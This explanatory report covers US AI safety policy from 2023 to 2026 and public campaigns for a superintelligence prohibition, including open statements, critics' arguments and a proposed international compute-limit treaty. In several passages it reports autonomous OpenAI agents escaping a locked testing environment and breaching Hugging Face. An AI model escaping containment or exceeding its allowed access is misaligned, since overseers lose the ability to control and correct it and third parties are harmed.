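# Public Campaigns on Superintelligence Risk after the US Government's Retreat from AI Safety Policy

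## What did the US government retreat from, and who could still reach it?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a system is still hypothetical, but several of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) openly say they are trying to build one. Many researchers, campaigners and voters would like them to stop, or at least to wait. Their main fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints, beginning with a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents were milder than the loss of control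 that people fear, because OpenAI could still switch the systems off.

The term "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. The administration's term therefore covers any AI, including spam filters, while campaigners mean only a hypothetical system that outperforms all humans.

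People who want limits on that system have two main ways to pursue them. Insider policy work means advising, briefing and drafting for officials and legislators, mostly out of public view. In 2024, for example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, helped a California state senator write a bill on frontier AI, which the governor then vetoed. Public mobilization targets citizens through open statements, published polls, protests and contact with representatives. One example is the October 2025 open statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Many groups do both, but they have to divide their money and staff between the two.

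The choice became sharper in 2025, when the US executive branch withdrew most of its safety requirements and commitments on frontier AI. A common argument for turning to the public is that the White House had cut off access, so insiders had little left to do. Whether that argument holds depends on what the government gave up and who still had access.

### What the 2023 order required

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The White House also promised an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can cancel it just as quickly.

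Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was enormous: Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Most of these told agencies to write guidance or reports. The part that bound frontier companies was short, and its text is in the Federal Register (2023). Using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defense, Biden told the Commerce Department to require three kinds of information from anyone developing a sufficiently large model:

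- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm, and what the company had done about the results.

Until Commerce set a more precise threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached in 2023. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and power. At that rate, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold for a model. Biden also specified the red-team results he wanted to see until official testing standards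 existed, including results on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, and copy itself.

Under these clauses, officials could not refuse a company permission to train or release a model. A company that reported its training run and worrying test results could still go ahead with the release. The United States therefore had no limit on superintelligence of the kind today's campaigners want, only a duty for companies to inform the government and the beginnings of a staff who could understand the information. The reporting duty was itself unfinished, because Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not completed it when Biden left office.

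### The retreat, step by step

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. As a result, companies no longer had to report large training runs to the government. Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, reproduces the US Code note that records the revocation.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing his science, AI and national security advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to draw up an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The review targeted agency work that the revocation of Biden's order had left in place.

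At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the assembled governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. The speech changed no rule, but it mattered diplomatically because the summits had begun in Britain in 2023 as meetings about safety, and the country where most frontier AI companies are based had now said it considered safety the wrong subject.

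In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government's small team for testing frontier models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The center remained in the same standards agency and kept the job of testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. But Lutnick narrowed its focus to what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and added the task of resisting foreign regulation of American firms.

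The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was similarly mixed. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations concerned faster construction, exports and deregulation, and one called for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding. But the plan also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks and backed research into interpreting and controlling AI models, both of which safety researchers had wanted for years.

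In December 2025, Trump went beyond retreating from federal AI policy and moved against state AI laws with Executive Order 14365. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Biden's earlier order as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". Preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, normally takes an act of Congress, and the Senate had voted it down that summer. Trump instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. No state law lapsed as a result, but any state thinking of passing one now had to consider the risk of a lawsuit.

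### Frontier AI returns to the White House in 2026

"The White House is closed" stopped being a fair summary on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, according to TechTarget). Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach, but noted that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. TechTarget questions how voluntary the arrangement will feel to companies that sell to federal agencies.

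Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, recount that the administration pulled an earlier version of the order when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony. According to The Next Web, that draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, and the milder text ended weeks of conflict inside the White House. This matters to anyone weighing insider work, because it shows that in May 2026 a mandatory testing regime stronger than anything in Biden's order had enough support inside the White House to reach a draft, though its supporters lost.

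The framework that emerged was also largely secret. On 4 August officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others on how the reviews would work, and the companies agreed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, using tests that may be classified. The order appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

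By September the companies' own runaway agents had made safety front-page news, and several chief executives, most loudly Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were asking for a slower pace. Trump refused, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese firms the advantage and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused the technology. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said on 29 September, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration the same day for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

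The occasion was the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Trump signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended without signing. Each company commits to four layers of checks: internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that verifies those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The signatories added that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

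Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Legally, this is the same position as in July 2023, when federal policy rested on voluntary promises from a handful of companies. The content is somewhat stronger now, since outside auditors and board committees are more specific than most corporate pledges. The bigger difference is that Biden announced his commitments as a step toward an executive order and legislation, whereas Trump, as Duball notes, still opposes a federal law.

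On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton summarized the stakes by saying that "the risk of not being first is high." He has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role the government should play. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter includes a review of how the government learns of AI breaches and hacks, with recommendations confined to existing authorities.

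The midterm elections of 3 November, in which Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, did not visibly change this course. Two days later, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) shows from the founding memorandum that the new body takes over the task force against state laws and mainly targets foreign actors, criminal organizations and fraud. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees are to "aim" to meet by the January date. These are the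 accord's first deadlines, and there is no penalty for missing them.

### Had access closed?

Organizations outside industry lost formal roles in advising the government on AI. Biden's order had told the Energy Department to consult academia, civil society and outside evaluators on its testing tools. It had also told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board of experts from companies, universities and government. In 2024 the department appointed civil rights leaders to that board, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. In its first days, the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. In 2025 advocates were left with the option open to everyone, which was to answer a request for comments on the Action Plan. That request drew more than 10,000 replies.

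The secret framework of August 2026 shows the same pattern. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies took part. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that lobbies for enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Outsiders with other interests complained too. Smaller AI companies and makers of open-weight models feared that customers would drift toward "government-approved" rivals, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is generally skeptical of regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". This evidence comes from an anonymous source and from people who were excluded, so it cannot show who argued for safety in private.

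Company leaders, by contrast, had direct access to the administration. According to AFP, Huang and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, were still advising the president in October 2026. In December 2025, after Huang had lobbied for months, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. When Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a counterintelligence scandal, Trump pressed Nvidia's board directly to take him back, and it did so within days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both episodes. Amodei was still included in the September meeting even though Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon.

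CAISI's technical staff also kept a role, though a less secure one. They still had their contacts at the companies and continued testing models. The Decoder reports that when the June order appeared, OpenAI proposed going further by making CAISI's pre-release tests compulsory for the most powerful models. The August framework instead divided the reviews among various officials. A specialist in cyberattacks or biological weapons could therefore still find someone in government to talk to, provided the subject was national security.

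Access to the White House did not guarantee influence, as the events of September 2026 show most clearly. Amodei had about as much access as a private citizen can have. He asked for a slower pace and met with the president, but the document he signed did not mention pace. The White House was closed to this one demand, whoever made it, and if Amodei could not get a slowdown, it is hard to see how a better-connected safety nonprofit could have.

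The word "closed" overstates how unreceptive the government was to smaller demands, especially in 2026. When the October 2025 statement came out, Trump had cancelled the reporting duties and was two months from his order against the states, so advocates of binding limits had good reason to think they were wasting their time. By May 2026, officials were arguing about mandatory testing. The Super Intelligence Force has instructions to work with public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so these groups now have an official body to contact. Whether it takes their views into account will be clearer once Clayton reports. The September meeting also complicates the insider-versus-public question. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the meeting as aimed at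 addressing Americans' fears about the technology. The administration felt it had to respond to public concern even though it barely consulted safety advocates.

### Doors outside the executive branch

Congress was the obvious alternative, but it was stuck for most of 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had made earlier House proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. The Congress that meets in January 2027 looks more promising. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they describe a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. They also cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

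Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. He does sign bipartisan bills when he likes them. On 3 December, the day of the meeting on the accord, he signed one that speeds up permits for energy projects and data centers and requires new data centers to cover the electricity demand they add (Associated Press, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). Hearings and subpoenas don't need his signature, and they may be the more useful powers for the next two years.

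The states kept their laws and continued to pass new ones, and after November Democrats held 30 governorships. Campaigns can also use the courts. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defense. A court can award damages and force the disclosure of documents. Lawsuits are a slow way to make policy, though, and the December permitting law has just limited who can sue to stop construction.

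Advocates now have less reason to hope that other governments will pursue AI safety where Washington has retreated. The European Union does have binding duties for the makers of the largest models. But the joint declaration from the New Delhi summit, as MeriTalk describes it, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", while the first summit's text focused heavily on safety. This new emphasis is close to the American position.

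That leaves the companies, which can change their conduct without anyone's permission. Their leaders have been more willing than the president to talk about binding rules, and the accord obliges them, at least morally, to accept an outside audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company will choose its own auditor, who will report to a committee of that company's board.

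## What did the October 2025 statement demand, and why was it addressed to the public?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with about 35 staff in the United States and Europe, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, nine months after Trump revoked Biden's order. In 30 words, the signatories call for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. They want it to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

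### What the thirty words cover

"Prohibition" was a stronger word than the Institute had used in 2023, when it asked for a pause. Signatories disagreed about whether it meant a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, called the text an "unequivocal call for a global ban", although the word "global" does not appear in it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's reading resembles drug regulation, which keeps a new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. But drug companies know which trials they have to run, and the statement does not specify what an AI company would have to show, so for now such a requirement would work as a ban.

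The prohibition applies to development, so a company that trained a superintelligence and never released it would still violate it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the goal as a ban until the technology can be deployed safely, which is a weaker demand. The difference matters because a system can do damage before its release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a locked testing environment, and a rule about deployment would not have covered that test.

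The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the word in its usual sense, for AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only "most" cognitive tasks. (The Institute's website now dates this release March 2026, but it is the one from the October 2025 launch.) A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and writing but could not run a company might count as superintelligence under "most" but not under "essentially all", and AI could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one.

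Before anyone has developed superintelligence, researchers must reach a consensus that its development will go safely. The signatories did not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or who would announce the consensus. Without these rules, a sizable minority of skeptics could prolong the ban indefinitely, and a government that wanted to end it could choose a panel more likely to call development safe.

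Because the statement also requires public buy-in, the ban would stay until people wanted it lifted, even if every researcher thought superintelligence was safe. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, justified this at the launch by saying that the developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK". A reader commenting on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, on thezvi, asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Probably none did, at least not in advance. The signatories can answer that none of those inventions carried a serious chance of killing everyone, but the commenter was right that the standard is very demanding. A public that simply disliked AI could keep a safe technology illegal. It is also unclear whether buy-in means a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and whether the Chinese public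 has a say as well as the American one.

The statement lacks three things a law would need: a threshold at which the ban begins to apply, someone to enforce it, and a way to check compliance. The Institute instead wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. An opinion becomes common knowledge only when each person who holds it also knows that the others do. A senator who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, and a published list of names can show her that she isn't. Each technical detail added to the statement would have given someone a reason not to sign.

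### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

Signature counts from launch day vary widely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports more than 700, and Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reports more than 1,000. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 that evening. The low figures probably cover the people it had recruited beforehand, while the high one includes members of the public who signed on the website. By about the end of October, the total was almost 65,000, according to the Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's site showed 71,390 on 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Roughly nine in ten of these signatures therefore came in the first ten days or so.

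The signatories' names attracted more attention than their number. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, both signed, and the signatories at launch included five Nobel laureates. Others who signed were Steve Wozniak of Apple, Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The Institute itself liked to point out that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, had both signed.

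CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* describes the recruitment of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his staff were reducing limits on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that another signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, had been among Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. (The article discloses that the Institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) Tegmark, the Institute's president, contrasted the new coalition with earlier disputes over AI, which he called "the nerds versus the nerds".

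A mixed list of signatories also protects against negative polarization, in which people oppose a policy because the other party supports it. If the public came to see limits on superintelligence as a Democratic cause, Republican politicians would have a reason to oppose those limits regardless of the risks. The statement is harder to identify with one party because both Bannon and Rice signed it.

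After signing the October statement, Bannon joined more than 60 other Trump allies in writing to the president in May 2026, asking him to test and approve the most powerful models before their release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. That request was much narrower than the prohibition, and it went to the one person who could grant it. The Institute had widened its coalition in March 2026, when unions and faith groups joined its Pro-Human AI Declaration. The declaration's section on superintelligence repeats the two conditions from October, as The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows.

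### Four public statements compared

The October text was the third prominent public statement on advanced AI since 2023, and a fourth followed in July 2026.

| Statement | Demand | Signatories | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000, including Musk, Wozniak, Bengio and Russell | All AI labs, with governments to step in if they refused |
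| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of experts and executives, including Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio | None named |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until both conditions hold | 71,390 by July 2026, including Hinton, Bannon and Rice | None named |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Develop tools that could slow automated AI development | 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies by early August, including Amodei | The US government |

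The heads of AI companies have mostly signed statements that did not restrict them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, which proposed no law and set no deadline or duty. Its organizers said they wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss. In 2025 Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major US developers, but he did not expect them to sign. Musk is the exception. He signed the 2023 pause letter, but at the same time he was quietly founding a company to compete with those he was asking to pause.

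"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. The text was again a single sentence. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day, all employees of companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

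The letter asks Washington to back work among several countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Headlines made this request sound bolder than it was, and CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the signatories as urging the government to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports more exactly that the employees wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company on the grounds that AI might at some point speed up AI development so much that the world would need to pace it.

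The employees asked for a way to check and carry out a slowdown, which the October statement had not included, but they did not repeat its demand to stop. They also addressed the US government by name, eighteen months into its retreat, so they evidently thought it was still worth asking.

### Was the statement a response to the retreat?

Safety advocates may have turned to the public because the US government had stopped listening to them, which would fit the political mood of 2025. The day after the AI Action Plan came out, Goldman (2025) guessed that safety advocates would recover only if something went wrong and the public pushed back. Shortly before the statement's launch, according to Transformer, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios had dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and David Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering".

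The Institute's history does not fit this idea so well, because its habit of publishing open letters began before the retreat. It published the pause letter in March 2023, seven months before Biden signed his executive order and almost two years before Trump revoked it. Nobody had shut the Institute out of the White House at that time.

The leaders also did not blame the White House when they gave their reasons at the launch. Aguirre complained that companies were "racing toward smarter-than-human AI" against the wishes of the public, scientists and religious leaders. Tegmark told AFP that companies should not pursue superintelligence without a regulatory framework. He was most explicit in an interview carried by CBS News, where he said company leaders are stuck in a race and feel "an irresistible pressure to keep going". He said campaigners should therefore stigmatize the race "to the point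 where the U.S. government just steps in".

The statement names no addressee, but according to Tegmark's explanation it was meant first for the public. He still expected a ban to come from Washington, and he thought public disapproval would eventually move the government to stop the companies. Some reporters took the statement as a message to the companies, and Nolan's 2025 article describes it as a call on the labs to halt.

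The demand probably changed from a pause to a prohibition more because the 2023 letter failed than because the government retreated from AI safety policy. None of the major companies paused, and the letter's most famous signatory began competing with them. An observer could reasonably conclude that companies would not stop voluntarily and that only a rule binding all of them would work.

The retreat affected whom the Institute recruited, since it would have had far less reason to seek out Bannon, Beck and Moore under a Democratic president. The Institute still worked with officials. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with it on the harms of AI companion apps. The Institute's public line on AI companies stayed much the same. In September 2026 its director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier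 models. He urged people to "pressure AI companies" to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems (Brakel, 2026, *Statement*).

### The quarrel over vagueness

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, became the statement's best-known critic, although the podcaster Wiblin notes that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, Ball called the statement counterproductive and argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", implying that people had agreed to the goal without seeing what it would require.

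The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague declaration is useful because people first need to discover that they share a concern, and can draft specific plans afterwards. Tegmark gave the example of child labor, which reformers rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered, correctly, that restrictions on child labor are far easier to carry out. An inspector can see a child in a factory, but nobody can look at a half-trained model and tell whether it will become a superintelligence. Still, Tegmark's example was about the order of events, and on that point his argument is stronger, because legislators normally write the definitions after enough people have decided that they want a law.

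Ball also objected to the conditions for lifting the ban. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. A ban "until proven safe" worried him more because he could not see how existing AI research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised by this because he had seen the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. thezvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. The signatories never set that level, and a researcher who would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe could join the consensus long before one who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance.

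Tegmark has also argued that regulators would not need to define superintelligence. According to Metaverse Imagen's *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?*, an unsigned summary of his debate with Ball, he proposed that they list the harms they want to prevent and require each developer to show that its system will not cause them. This would be easier to write into law, but it would be a different policy, closer to Russell's reading, because it would apply to any AI that might cause those harms, not only to superintelligence.

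### What a prohibition could look like in practice

The most detailed answer to Ball comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out to describe what the prohibition would mean in practice. They do not try to detect superintelligence. They limit what goes into making it, starting with the number of computing operations in a training run:

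- above 10^24 operations, training is illegal;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and works under monitoring;
- below 10^22, anyone may train freely.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required only a report. By 2025, companies had already passed it with downloadable models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and too high a limit might allow an irreversible mistake.

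This is far more than some signatories thought they were asking for. thezvi reads the statement as a narrow request not to build anything that might plausibly be superintelligence, and expects that a reasonable version would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop most frontier training at once. The disagreement is about whether warning signs will let a government recognize the last safe model before someone trains the next one. A government can wait only if they will, and Scher and colleagues doubt it.

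A limit on computing would not work for long unless research slowed too. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer would need only 10^24 operations to do what takes 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

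Enforcement would focus on chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, power consumption and espionage. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to those sites to verify that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

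The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. If another country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements, so force is clearly a possibility.

The restrictions could end once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions expand on the statement's scientific condition but include nothing equivalent to public buy-in, which is odd for a plan meant to put the statement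 into practice.

Scher and colleagues list many of the plan's major drawbacks: the world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and investors would lose money. They also admit that the plan may become less effective over time, because companies have begun to get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training would not restrict. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding the rest in stages, since no government is yet willing to sign the whole agreement.

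Other advocates think a prohibition cannot be achieved. The AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read 2025 scenario of AI disaster, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. A date is easier to put into law than a requirement for scientific consensus, but it is arbitrary, because 2040 could arrive with the safety problem unsolved.

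### Who would enforce it, and would rivals obey?

Ball argued that a ban would require global coordination and that the coordinating body would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House AI adviser, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. As thezvi summarizes their position, the only alternative to building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible is a global organization with essentially unchecked power.

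One of Ball's critics pointed out that governments ban unsafe products without creating such a body. But most bans can work despite some cheating, while this one could fail if a single secret project built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power even more. They estimate that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit the enforcers by giving them narrow powers, sharing control among several countries and making their work transparent. Their answer is reasonable for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, though Ball was right that the details would not feel nice to sign. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would be accepting inspectors, tracked researchers and possible military action to prevent something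 that may never happen.

The critics and the planners agree about rivals more than the public argument suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would need perhaps a couple of years. A purely American prohibition would therefore gain very little time, so supporters of the statement have to believe that a deal with Beijing is possible. The technology critic Tristan Harris, who signed, cites as a precedent Xi Jinping's personal request for an agreement with Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. That deal required neither country to give up anything it was racing to build, so it is weak evidence that a much harder deal is possible.

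The companies face the same problem with each other. In a conditional pause, each company promises to stop training more powerful models if its rivals credibly do the same, so the companies need a way to check that the others have stopped. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the July 2026 letter as a request for a "verifiable brake". Better verification would help both a pause among companies and a treaty between countries, so people who signed the October statement and people who consider it naive could support work on verification for the same reason.

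### What is a signature worth?

When the statement launched, Futurism doubted that another open letter would have any effect. The results of the pause letter support that doubt. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major company paused, and Musk, who signed it, still founded xAI.

The signature count is therefore poor evidence of how much people will do, and a politician learns almost nothing from one more name added to 70,000. Some individual signatures mean more because the signers had something to lose. Bannon was opposing the policy of a president whose movement he speaks for, and the Institute reported signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who were asking for a ban on their employers' stated goal. The Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter that such a broad list rebuts critics who used to dismiss the subject for lacking mainstream support.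 That gain is real but modest, because the list makes the concern respectable without showing that anyone will vote on it.

A failed letter may also set a movement back, though this is one blogger's judgment. thezvi welcomed the 2023 pause letter when it appeared but now thinks he was wrong to. He writes that opponents used it for years to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, as if they had all wanted to stop everything at once, and that it weakened the more careful extinction statement that followed two months later.

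Ball's view of government gives the statement some unexpected support. He told Wiblin that in a democracy the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government is supposed to react to it. An open statement can make that impulse visible, even if it gives little guidance on how the government should react. Kokotajlo remembers colleagues at OpenAI saying that they had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas), because an angry public would not let them build it. If his memory is accurate, some people at the company already believed that the public could stop them.

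## What do Americans say they want, and how much does it depend on the question?

Signatures show only the views of people who chose to sign, so campaigners also use polls to try to show legislators what their other constituents think. The Future of Life Institute hired Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It published the results on 19 October and its statement three days later, so reporters writing about signatories such as Bannon and Prince Harry could also quote a new figure for public support.

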